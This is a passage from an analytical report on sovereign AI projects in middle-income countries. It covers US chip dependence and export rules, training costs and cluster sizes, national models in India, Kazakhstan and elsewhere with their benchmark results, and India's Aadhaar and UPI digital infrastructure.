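More than three-fifths of the projects in the CNAS index disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. About half of all sovereign AI projects therefore have a known American partner. Nvidia probably supplies more of the infrastructure projects than the 45% in the index, because some projects, such as Cape Town's, have not disclosed which chips they use.

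The dependence extends beyond chips. American companies also lead in servers (Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Dell and Supermicro), cloud platforms (Amazon and Oracle) and networking (Cisco). CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between the April and August editions of the index. This could mean that governments are using more domestic suppliers or that they are announcing projects before choosing suppliers. Spain's planned 1HealthAI supercomputer, for example, has only Spanish and European partners so far, but its chips have not been announced.

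Huawei is the main alternative to American chip designers, but it has at most one disclosed chip project in the index. CNAS names only Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Cerebras as chip designers that appear in at least two projects. The index does not cover ordinary commercial sales, in which Huawei could have a larger share.

Governments avoid Huawei partly because they fear US penalties. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists the possible penalties as prison, fines and the loss of export privileges. A country that depends on Nvidia for most of its computing has good reason to fear losing export privileges, even if it doubts that it would ever face an American court.

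### American rules on chip sales

The United States uses export licences to decide who can buy advanced chips, and it has changed its rules repeatedly. The Biden administration issued the most ambitious of these rules, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, it divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies faced few restrictions, and countries in the bottom tier could not buy advanced chips.

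Brazil, Mexico and other countries in between had quotas. An organisation could import up to 1,700 H100s, or their equivalent, without a licence. Beyond that, organisations without special approval could together buy 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if their government reached an agreement with Washington. An approved company that met strict security requirements could get up to 320,000. If each of the 38,231 chips on India's portal counted as an H100, they would have used about three-quarters of the basic national quota.

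In May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but it did not formally repeal it at that time. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule and had to go before Congress first. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected little practical effect because the office cannot force BIS to enforce anything. But a government planning a data centre could not be sure which law would apply by the time its chips were ready to ship.

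Later rules have focused more on who the buyer is than on national quotas. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a company needs a licence to sell advanced chips to any firm with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, Macau or certain other countries, wherever the firm is located. Selling them to a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia therefore requires a licence, just as it would in Shanghai.

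On 16 November BIS went further with an interim rule that requires licences for five more countries and restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). These data centres rent computing to other companies, so the rule makes it riskier to build a national industry on hosting.

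### American offers

Washington also promotes chip sales. The American AI Exports Program, which follows an executive order by President Donald Trump, supports groups of companies that sell complete AI packages abroad, combining hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications. It had drawn 78 applications by the summer, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The agency said chosen packages might receive help with government buyers, access to federal financing and faster export licensing.

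In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups under 19 lead companies, including Microsoft and IBM. The department now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with SI short for "Super Intelligence" (Prokerala, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*, 2026). Being chosen does not give a group a contract, but it does bring government support, including priority export reviews (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

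Faster licences and cheap loans could be very valuable to a middle-income government, but a full package would also tie it to American suppliers at every layer, from chips to applications. Leaving would then mean replacing everything at once. A second route, opened on 30 November, is better suited to a government that wants only part of the system. It supports groups formed around a specific foreign deal, and they need to supply only the layers the buyer asks for. A government could use it to buy chips and run an open-weight model of its choice on them.

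Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If they are right, the programme will mainly affect the speed and financing of middle-income countries' purchases, and will do little for poorer countries that American companies were not already pursuing.

### What a national training run costs

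Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, asked whether Brazil or Mexico could afford to train a large language model from scratch. They concluded that a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cost $8–14 million on H100 chips. That is about the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and about one and a half times the estimated compute for A.X K1.

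They calculate the number of chips as

chips = total FLOP / (training time in seconds × peak speed of one chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, which they set at 0.552. A 90-day run lasts 7.776 million seconds, so the formula gives

3 × 10²⁴ / (7.776 × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.552) ≈ 350 chips.

The study prices an H100 at $33,000 and adds 30% for the rest of the server, which makes $42,900 per installed chip and $15.0 million for 350 chips. Brazil's 16% import duty raises this to $17.4 million. The results table instead gives about $13.8 million for both countries, which does not quite match the formula and seems to leave out the duty. Electricity costs only about $0.1 million. A 150-day run would need 210 chips and cost about $9 million.

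DeepSeek reported that its run used 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. Over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, that comes to about 1,290 chips, 3.7 times the formula's estimate. At the study's prices they would cost $55 million, or $64 million with the Brazilian duty. Both figures exceed the $52 million that Malagon and colleagues set as the most a government could reasonably spend, based on the first-year investment in a Mexican public internet programme.

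The utilisation figure is wrong. DeepSeek's run works out at about 15% of the H100's peak speed, not 55%, and A.X K1's at 10–15%. The peak applies only to the least precise arithmetic the chip can do. Training also uses more precise arithmetic, and chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

As Malagon and colleagues argue, a longer run still makes the project affordable. Spreading DeepSeek's GPU-hours over 150 days would take about 775 chips, costing $33 million, or $39 million in Brazil, which is below the ceiling but four times the study's figure. A cluster this size would also be easier to connect to the grid. By the study's method, it would draw about 0.9 megawatts, compared with about 1.5 megawatts for the 90-day cluster. Sites in São Paulo or the Mexican city of Querétaro would start to need extra permits and equipment at 1 megawatt.

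These sums leave out failed runs, staff and data. DeepSeek's GPU-hour count also excludes its earlier research and experiments. A team training its first large model would probably make more mistakes than DeepSeek did.

Renting would be much cheaper than buying for a single model. At about ₹150 an hour, the unsubsidised price of a high-end chip on India's portal, DeepSeek's 2.788 million GPU-hours would cost $4–5 million. A government would have to run its own chips day and night for about three years before buying became cheaper than renting at that price. If it used them only a fifth of the time, as Telecomlive reported for India's portal, this would take about 15 years, and the chips would be obsolete long before then. Buying makes financial sense only for a state that can keep its chips busy, though a state may still pay extra for control.

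### How national clusters compare with the frontier

Electric power is a convenient way to compare clusters, because developers of the largest data centres publish it more often than chip counts. Syed and colleagues use 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The table applies this rate to several national projects. Its figures are for IT power, which covers the computers but not their cooling, except for the Stargate UAE figure, which covers the whole campus.

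| Cluster | Power, megawatts |
|---|---|
| African Compute Initiative, if its whole grant bought H100 servers (about 100 chips) | 0.1 |
| The 1.1-exaflop system India has ordered (about 550 H100s) | 0.7 |
| A DeepSeek-size training run over 90 days (1,290 chips) | 1.6 |
| South Korea's A.X K1 (1,536 chips) | 2.0 |
| Every chip in India's portal (38,231, if all like the H100) | 49 |
| Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026 | 946 |
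| Stargate UAE, planned | up to 5,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate of the electrical power of Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, is about 19 times the power of all the chips in India's portal. The gap in computing is probably larger, because newer chips do more work per watt. Colossus 2 was also built to train very large models, whereas the portal's chips come from more than a dozen Indian companies, so no developer could easily use them all for one run.

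A cluster of 1–2 megawatts can train a model like A.X K1 over a few months, and even Cape Town's cluster can fine-tune one. But no middle-income country outside China has close to enough computing power to train a frontier model. India's portal, one of the largest schemes, would have to grow many times over to do so.

### Power, water and local opposition

The difference in size also matters for the environment. Syed and colleagues estimated that a cluster of 1,024 H100s in India, with water-based cooling in a hot climate, would use 22.9 million litres of water a year, enough for about 630 people at 100 litres a day each. It would also cause 13,795 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, because most of India's electricity comes from coal.

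If all the chips in India's portal ran non-stop under the same conditions, they would use about 860 million litres of water a year. That is a lot for one town to supply, but less than 1% of the 150 billion litres that India's data centres used in 2024. Immersing the chips in liquid to cool them would cut water use by 98%.

Emissions depend heavily on location. The same cluster would emit 1,964 tonnes a year in Kenya, which has a much cleaner grid, and 412 in Sweden. The Kenyan figure is a seventh of the Indian one. This favours regional facilities in countries with clean power, although their neighbours would have to accept sending data abroad.

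Syed and colleagues conclude that no country can maximise sovereignty, minimise environmental damage and give its citizens the cheapest resources all at once. They are right, but the trade-off matters little for a cluster of 1 or 2 megawatts and much more for a campus of several thousand. Governments that host large commercial projects are therefore more likely to face protests like those in Brazil, Mexico and Johor than governments that buy a small cluster for themselves.

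## How national models are made and how good they are

A government with its own or rented chips can make a national model by training one from scratch, continuing to train a published model on local text, or fine-tuning a published model on a small set of examples. Each option costs much less than the one before it but leaves more of the decisions to the foreign developer.

### Training from scratch

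Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru, trained two models from scratch on chips that the IndiaAI Mission subsidised. The company's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes how the team first collected web pages, code, mathematics, specialist material and writing in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. The team also used models to generate synthetic text for every category.

The next stage was pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token. The smaller model, with about 30 billion parameters, was trained on 16 trillion tokens, and the larger one, with about 105 billion, on 12 trillion. After pretraining, a model can only continue a text. In supervised fine-tuning, the models then learned to respond to requests from prompts paired with good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the models attempted tasks in mathematics,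 coding and web search. A program scored each attempt, for example by running the code, and adjusted the parameters to make successful answers more likely.

Sarvam's larger model uses about 10 billion of its parameters on each token. Its pretraining took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, by the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. That is roughly a third of the compute used for South Korea's A.X K1 and less than a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Nvidia reports that Sarvam trained on more than 4,096 H100 chips.

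A smaller run needs far fewer chips. Soket AI, another Indian startup, trained its model EKA-1 on 896 H100s, according to the company's *EKA-1 Technical Report*. The final run took 37 days and about 794,000 chip-hours, which would cost around $1.3 million at the unsubsidised price on India's compute portal.

The scarcer input is people who can keep hundreds or thousands of chips working together and clean text in dozens of languages. In return, the developer chooses the training text and vocabulary, owns the weights and can repeat the process. In India the developer is a private company, Sarvam, so the government can run the published models but does not decide what goes into the next one.

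### Continuing the training of a published model

The second route starts with an open-weight model's parameters and continues pretraining on new text. *Sherkala-Chat* (2025) reports that its team built the Kazakh model of that name by training the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on another 45.3 billion tokens. Of these, 19.45 billion were Kazakh, 19.45 billion English, and 6.4 billion Russian and Turkish. The English text helps the model apply to Kazakh what it already learned in English. Russian is widely used in Kazakh offices and universities, and Turkish is a related language.

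By the same rule, this run took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a three-hundredth of Sarvam's larger run and within reach of a university group. But Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the Kazakh project's text makes up only about 0.3% of the model's training data. Whoever holds the weights therefore cannot check most of that data.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning needs the least compute. If a ministry trains an 8-billion-parameter model in three passes over 100,000 examples of good answers, each about 1,000 tokens long, the training takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 working at a tenth of its peak speed would finish in 20 hours, much less time than it would take to write the examples.

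Sarvam also used this route, fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 into a translation model, Sarvam-Translate. According to Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*, the model handles long documents in 15 of India's 22 official languages and single paragraphs in all 22. Fine-tuning works well for a narrow job like this, but it adds little knowledge, so a model that lacks information about Kazakh land law will still lack most of it afterwards.

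| | From scratch | Continued training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6.5 to 22 trillion tokens in recent Indian models | 45 to 150 billion tokens in Kazakh models | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples |
| Compute, FLOP | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | 10²¹ to 10²³ | Around 10¹⁹ |
| People | A large specialist team | A research group with good local text | A few engineers and people who know the subject |
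| What the state can control | Text, vocabulary, weights and the next version | Weights and the added text | Weights and how the model answers |

### Why Hindi and Kazakh cost more than English

Before a model reads text, a tokeniser cuts it into pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Developers build the vocabulary by finding the strings of characters that occur most often in their training text. When that text is mostly English, common English words each get their own piece, while words in other languages are split into fragments.

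In the worst case the tokeniser falls back on bytes, the units in which computers store text. The Hindi word for water, पानी (*pānī*), has four characters of three bytes each, so it can take up to 12 tokens where "water" takes one. Kazakh is also difficult because it builds long words by adding many endings. *Кітаптарымызда*, for example, means "in our books". A tokeniser that split it into its stem and endings would produce four tokens, against three for the English phrase, but one that fell back on bytes would produce 28.

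Inc42's *Sarvam AI Launches Indic Language Model 'Sarvam-1'* reported in 2024 that a word that takes one token in English could take four to eight in some Indian languages. At that rate, a ten-word sentence takes 10 tokens in English and 40 to 80 in those languages. Sarvam's first tokeniser reduced the 40 to 80 tokens to between 14 and 21.

A language that needs more tokens per word takes more computation to process, and a model can read less of it at once. A limit of 4,096 tokens allows about 4,000 words of English at one token per word, but only 500 to 1,000 words of a language that needs four to eight.

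Indian developers have built tokenisers that represent Indian languages in fewer tokens. Soket trained more than 200 candidates and chose one that needs 69% fewer tokens than Alibaba's Qwen3 on the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. Chariot, a startup in Noida, used the fact that Indian scripts have letters with the same sounds to map 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto a shared alphabet of 350. The news agency IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported that this cut token counts by up to 2.5 times compared with OpenAI's tokeniser. It also improved results in Indian languages by 5–8% for the same amount of computing.

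Changing the vocabulary is easiest when a model is trained from scratch, because the model must see a new token many times to learn what it means. Continued training can also work, and the Sherkala team used it to enlarge Llama's vocabulary by 25%, according to Middle East AI News' *Inception & MBZUAI unveil Kazakh LLM*. Fine-tuning uses too little text for this, so a fine-tuned model usually keeps the disadvantages of its foreign tokeniser.

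### Stretching scarce text

Sherkala's training data included 19.45 billion Kazakh tokens, less than 0.2% of the amount of text Sarvam used for its larger model. No team could train a strong model on Kazakh alone. Even the Indian models trained from scratch got much of their ability from English, code and synthetic text.

Where training text is scarce, developers add to it by translating documents from other languages or by having a larger model write new ones. The Institute of Smart Systems and Artificial Intelligence (ISSAI) at Nazarbayev University in Astana did both for KazLLM, Kazakhstan's first large language model. ISSAI (2024) describes a training set of more than 150 billion tokens that its staff "collected, curated, synthesized and translated".

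Translated text is good at teaching a model grammar and vocabulary, but it does not add local knowledge, because an English article about American tax law is still about American tax law in Kazakh. It also passes on the translator's mistakes. Some of the best evidence on how much local knowledge matters comes from Brazil. In 2023 the company Maritaca AI continued training Meta's first Llama models on Portuguese text, using no more than 3% of the original training budget. Its largest model, Sabiá-65B, matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 14 Portuguese tests. By comparing tests originally written in Portuguese with translated ones, the team found that most of the gain came from knowledge about Brazil rather than better command of the language. For a government with a small budget, this is a reason to digitise its own archives, textbooks and court records before paying for more translation.

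### Which foreign models governments build on

CNAS tracks about 63 government-backed model projects. Of these, 25 name a foreign model as their base and 21 are training from scratch, which leaves about 17 that disclose neither. CNAS finds Meta's Llama in 14 of the 25, with Google's Gemma and the French company Mistral's models tied for second.

Three-fifths of the known foreign base models are American. Llama is the most common, probably because many of these projects began when it was the strongest open-weight family. Chinese models were almost absent before 2025, but CNAS now finds them in six countries. Alibaba's Qwen appears in Egypt, Uganda, Thailand, Singapore and the UAE, and the Chinese company 01.AI helped build Kazakhstan's largest model. The true American share could be lower if the undisclosed base models are mostly Chinese.

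The number of projects training models from scratch has roughly doubled every year. CNAS puts their share at about 40% of model projects, although 21 out of 63 projects is a third. The 40% figure may leave out projects whose method is unknown. About two-thirds of the models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, less than a fortieth as many as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

### India's models

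India has released more new national models this year than the other countries discussed here. The table covers the models with published training totals. The compute figures are calculated with the six-operations rule and include only pretraining.

| Model | Parameters, billions (used per token) | Training text, trillions of tokens | Compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 106 (10) | 12 | 7 × 10²³ |
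| Sarvam 30B | 32 (2.4) | 16 | 2 × 10²³ |
| Param2 | 17 (2.4) | 22 | 3 × 10²³ |
| EKA-1 | 26 (3.6) | 6.5 | 1 × 10²³ |

In Sarvam's own tests, its larger model, Sarvam 105B, appears to match the best foreign models of its size. It scored 90.6 on MMLU, a long-established test of general knowledge, against 90.0 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. But it scored 45.0 against 50.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

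Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) found a much larger gap in April, using an index that combines several newer and harder tests. The two models at the top of the table were the overall leader and the best open-weight model on that index at the start of the year.

| Model | Index score, early 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | 51 |
| GLM-4.7 (Chinese, open-weight) | 42 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 |
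| Mistral Small 4 | 27 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 23 |
| Sarvam 105B | 18 |
| Sarvam 30B | 12 |
| Sarvam M, the company's previous model | 8 |

The contrast probably comes from the choice of tests. Most good models now score around 90 on MMLU, so it no longer separates them. On a hard test of command-line tasks, Sarvam 105B completed 1.5%, against 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model of the same size. It also tended to guess, scoring −60 on a test of factual recall that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Sarvam did beat GLM-4.5-Air on some tasks that involve several steps and outside tools.

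A national model might still be worth having if it were better in Indian languages, and Sarvam's results suggest that its model is. The company wrote 110 prompts in English and translated them into 22 languages, each in both the native script and the Latin letters that people often use in messages. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam 105B won 90% of the comparisons on average. This is good evidence that it writes Indian languages well, including in the informal form that other tests ignore, but weak evidence that it knows much about India, because the questions were first written in English and most of the criteria concern the writing.

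Soket ran a more demanding comparison for the launch of EKA-1 in November. MILU is a multiple-choice knowledge test in Indian languages, and XQuAD-IN is a set of questions about passages of text.

| Model | MILU, % | XQuAD-IN, % |
|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer | 72.6 | 90.2 |
| Google Gemma 4 26B | 69.6 | 89.7 |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-27B | 57.4 | 80.2 |
| EKA-1 | 49.9 | 86.0 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 49.3 | 86.8 |
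| Sarvam 30B | 48.3 | 62.6 |

Soket competes with Sarvam, but it had no reason to favour Google's Gemma, and it ranked its own model, EKA-1, fourth out of eight. Both Indian models trail Gemma by about 20 points on knowledge in Indian languages, even though Gemma is a general model of about the same size. EKA-1 came first on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, with 95.1%. It also produces long answers about three times as fast as Sarvam 30B on the same hardware. Its scores may rise, because Soket released it before completing the reinforcement learning stage. Soket had also not published any safety results at the time of release.

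### Who the Indian models are for

Sarvam is aiming the latest version of its 105B model at the cheap end of the market. According to Kanchwala's *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, the update of 22 November averaged 73.9 across eight tests of conversational agents, a tenth of a point below Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and well above the 66.3 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Flash-Lite is among Google's lightest and cheapest models, so on these tests Sarvam matches the low end of the frontier companies' ranges. It charges ₹25 (about 27 cents) per million output tokens, roughly a third of Google's price. A compressed version fits on one graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory, which even a small agency could afford. Sarvam uses the 105B model in its assistant, Indus, and its smaller model in Samvaad, a platform for building conversational agents.

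Param2 comes from BharatGen, a publicly funded research consortium. BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026) reports a context limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 128,000 for Sarvam 105B, so Param2 could not read a long court judgment in one go. Its licence also forbids commercial use, so the startups that India wants to encourage cannot build products with it. Sarvam, a private company, released its models under Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use.

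Interest in Param2 has been modest. By autumn, users had downloaded it 94 times from AIKosh, the government's portal for models and data. PromptLayer's *Param2-17B-A2.4B-Thinking* reports about 34,000 downloads from Hugging Face, the main international site for open-weight models, though a download can be an automated copy or a single trial. BharatGen has also worked with Maharashtra's state government on MahaGPT, a system for public administration, according to Voice&Data's *BharatGen launches 17B AI model in 22 Indian languages*.

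The newest models are smaller and meant for narrower jobs. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) reports the joint launch of EKA-1 and Dhīr in early November. Soket's chief executive described EKA-1 as a model for banking, financial services and cybersecurity. ZenteiQ's Dhīr has versions with 2 and 5 billion parameters that can run offline on a phone, for use in defence or places with poor coverage. Chariot-1 followed on 26 November. Faisal's *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (2026) lists three sizes, of 10.7 billion, 1.7 billion and 745 million parameters. Chariot trained all three in one run, which it found 62% faster than training them separately, and added a model that speaks English and ten Indian languages. Foreign developers have less reason to build offline models and speech systems for Indian users,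 so projects like these fill a clearer gap than another general chatbot would.

### Kazakhstan's models

Kazakhstan has about 20 million people and three national models, and no Kazakh team built any of them from scratch on its own. NITEC, the state IT company, lists AlemLLM with 247 billion parameters, KazLLM with 70 billion and Sherkala with 8 billion.

ISSAI began work on KazLLM in April 2024 and spent five months training 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions on top of Llama, according to Nazarbayev University. Its licence, like Param2's, allows only non-commercial use. A few months later, the Emirati company Inception and an AI university in Abu Dhabi built Sherkala on a supercomputer that G42 and Cerebras developed. Sherkala scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter KazLLM on several tests.

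AlemLLM is much larger, but less is known about its origins. CNAS reports that 01.AI gave direct technical support and that the model is reportedly built on a proprietary Chinese base model. The Astana Times' *AlemLLM Kazakh Language Model Now Publicly Available* calls the underlying platform "YuAI Lightning", which looks like a garbled form of Yi-Lightning, 01.AI's closed model. Kazakhstan has published the finished weights, so nobody can switch the model off, but it would probably need 01.AI's help again to make a successor. In June, the newspaper Ак Жайык's *Бывший вице-министр Дмитрий Мун возглавил компанию по созданию казахстанского ИИ* reported that Kazakhstan and 01.AI had since set up a joint company, Q.AI, led by a former Kazakh vice-minister, to build local language models.

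In averages over six standard tests published by its developers, AlemLLM scored 92.1%, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 with 90.8%, OpenAI's GPT-4o with 86.2% and KazLLM with 85.5%. But QwQ-32B, a free Alibaba model about an eighth of AlemLLM's size, scored 91.4%. All these rivals date from 2024 or early 2025, and frontier models have improved a lot since.

Tests written for Kazakhstan are a better guide to how useful a model is there. Togmanov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) built KazMMLU, a test of 23,000 questions in Kazakh and Russian, because Kazakh had few dedicated models and few tests to judge them by. A test like this costs far less to build than a model and lets a government compare models from every supplier, foreign or domestic.

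The government plans to connect AlemLLM to eGov, its public services portal, and NITEC already lists a conversational guide to public services, a meeting transcription tool and a translator as live. But a national model has to compete with a foreign one that already works in the local language. OpenAI's finance chief said in June that Kazakh and Azerbaijani were the fastest-growing languages on ChatGPT (Kemelova, 2026, *Kazakh, Azerbaijani Emerge as Fastest-Growing Languages on ChatGPT*).

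### Indonesia, Uganda and a shared Latin American model

Most other middle-income countries, and some poorer ones, have adapted foreign models. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI began with Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The telephone company Indosat and the technology group GoTo worked with AI Singapore, a government programme, to train these models further on Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese text. Javanese has tens of millions of speakers but little written material online, so it gains more from the extra training than Indonesian does.

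In 2025 Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, further trained Alibaba's Qwen 3 on about 30 Ugandan languages. The resulting Sunflower models have 14 and 32 billion parameters. Sunbird found that they understood most of those languages better than the leading closed models of the time. A small team could do this because the large companies had put little effort into these languages. Indian developers have a harder task, since Google and OpenAI have strong commercial reasons to make their models good at Hindi.

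Latam-GPT is the main regional attempt. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence leads it, and universities, libraries and other institutions across Latin America contribute text. The model too builds on Llama. The participants split the cost of training and pool their text because no single country has enough. Sharing is easier than it would be in Africa or South Asia because most people in the region read Spanish or Portuguese.

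### Is adapting foreign models enough?

CNAS finds that governments with model projects usually think of sovereignty over a model as the ability to run, modify and govern it at home, without depending on a foreign company's service. An open-weight model already gives them that ability.

Test scores support adapting an existing model rather than training one from scratch. Gemma beats India's own models of similar size on knowledge in Indian languages. Base models also improve quickly, as Sarvam's results show. Sarvam M, which the company adapted from Mistral Small, scored 8 on the Artificial Analysis index. Sarvam then trained a model from scratch that scored 18, but by then Mistral's Small 4 scored 27, so a team that adapted Small 4 would have started nine points ahead.

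Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, argued the opposite at a conference in Bengaluru in November, warning that India could become a "digital colony". He compared its use of ChatGPT to the colonial trade in which India exported cotton and imported cloth. Indian users' questions leave the country, help to train foreign models and come back as a product, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026).

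This is a fair criticism of renting AI from abroad, but it does not apply to running a foreign open-weight model on machines in India, because no data leaves the country. Sarvam now sells such a service, Token Factory, which runs several open-weight models from other developers on chips in India. When critics accused the company of abandoning its mission, its other co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, answered that many Indian businesses need their data to stay in the country.

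The better argument for training a model from scratch is that Meta or Alibaba may stop publishing new ones. CNAS attributes the rise in such projects to fear of a cut-off. A country whose team has already trained a model from scratch could carry on alone. The team can also choose a vocabulary that suits local languages, and it knows exactly what text the model was trained on. A weaker model can also be good enough for a specific job. Switzerland trained Apertus from scratch, and the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout does.

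These benefits depend on maintaining the skill, which does not require a national champion. A training run the size of EKA-1's costs little more than a million dollars in chip time, so a government could fund one every year and still let its ministries use whichever model works best.

Sarvam next plans a much larger model, with a trillion parameters, for coding, cybersecurity and the design of biological molecules, work that Raghavan said small models cannot do. If that model used a tenth of its parameters at a time and were trained on as much text as the 105B model, training would take about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would occupy 4,096 H100s for about 80 days at the efficiency of DeepSeek's and SK Telecom's runs. The training compute would still be about a fourteenth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

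## Digital public infrastructure: how it was built, governed and contested

India's government presents its subsidised compute portal and its national models as the next layer of a system it began building in 2009. The earlier layers are Aadhaar, a numbered identity for every resident, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets customers of different banks pay each other within seconds. Brazil has a similar payment system called Pix. Officials and development agencies call all three digital public infrastructure (DPI). More than a billion people rely on these systems, and judges, economists and trade negotiators have argued about them for over a decade.

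### What the term covers

In 2023, under India's presidency, the G20, a forum of large economies, agreed to describe DPI as shared digital systems that are secure and interoperable and that give people fair access to public or private services "at societal scale". Interoperable systems let customers of one provider deal with customers of another. Under this description, DPI should respect human rights and be governed by laws and enabling rules so that it promotes development, inclusion, innovation, trust and competition.

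The G20 said only that digital public infrastructure (DPI) *can* use open standards, so its description can include Aadhaar, whose operator does not publish its code. The leaders also called DPI an "evolving concept", which gives governments wide freedom to decide what counts as DPI.

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) is a set of shared systems that a tax office, a bank and a phone company can all use for their own purposes. In e-government, by contrast, a department puts its own services online. A website for filing tax returns is e-government, because nobody else can build on it.

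Digital public infrastructure also differs from a state-owned platform, such as a public bank's app, which serves customers directly and has an incentive to keep them. On UPI, a customer of the State Bank of India can use Google's app to pay a shopkeeper who banks with HDFC and uses a rival app. The customer can change apps without changing banks. Ownership does not determine whether a system counts as digital public infrastructure, since a state agency runs Aadhaar, a company owned by banks runs UPI and a central bank runs Pix.

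### Checking an identity with Aadhaar

The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issued the first Aadhaar number in 2010, and about 1.3 billion people now hold one. At enrolment, an operator records the person's name, address, date of birth and gender, takes a photograph and scans ten fingerprints and both irises. Software then compares the new record with all existing ones to prevent anyone from getting two numbers.

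Anyone can copy a twelve-digit number, so the holder's identity has to be checked when it is used. For example, a woman collecting subsidised rice from a ration shop gives her number and puts a finger on a scanner, which encrypts the print so that only UIDAI can read it. The request goes through the state food department, which needs UIDAI's permission to make such checks, and then through an intermediary with a secure line to UIDAI's data centre. Software there finds the one record stored under that number, compares the prints and returns a yes or a no.

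The reply contains no name or address. UIDAI learns which agency asked and when, but not what the check was for. In a fuller version called e-KYC ("know your customer"), UIDAI also sends the person's name, address and photograph, with their consent. A bank can then open an account without paper documents. A code sent to the person's phone or a scan of their face can replace the fingerprint.

The software scores how similar two prints are and accepts any score above a threshold. A higher threshold stops more impostors but also wrongly rejects more people, especially labourers and the elderly, whose fingerprints are often worn. In 2018 UIDAI's head told India's Supreme Court that about 12% of the checks for government services failed. UIDAI counted some 27 billion checks of all kinds in the year to March 2025, about 74 million a day.

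### Following one UPI payment

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) launched the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) in 2016. A State Bank of India customer can use it through the PhonePe app to buy ₹300 of vegetables from a grocer who banks with HDFC.

1. Asha scans the grocer's QR code. It contains a UPI address, a short name that stands for a bank account. She enters ₹300 and her PIN, which NPCI's own code inside the app encrypts, so PhonePe never sees it.
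2. PhonePe passes the order to a partner bank, because an app company cannot connect to UPI by itself. The partner bank forwards it to NPCI's central switch.
3. The switch looks up the account behind the grocer's address.
4. The switch sends a debit request to the State Bank of India, which checks the PIN and the balance and takes ₹300 from Asha's account.
5. The switch instructs HDFC to add ₹300 to the grocer's account.
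6. Confirmations travel back to both phones, usually within seconds.

At this point no money has passed between the two banks. NPCI adds up what each bank owes the others, and the banks settle the difference through the central bank several times a day. If the State Bank's customers paid HDFC's customers ₹900 million in one interval and received ₹850 million, the State Bank transfers only ₹50 million. The method is cheap, but it means HDFC pays the grocer before it receives the money.

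Everything also depends on the switch. When it failed in March and April 2025, payments stopped across the country whatever app people were using.

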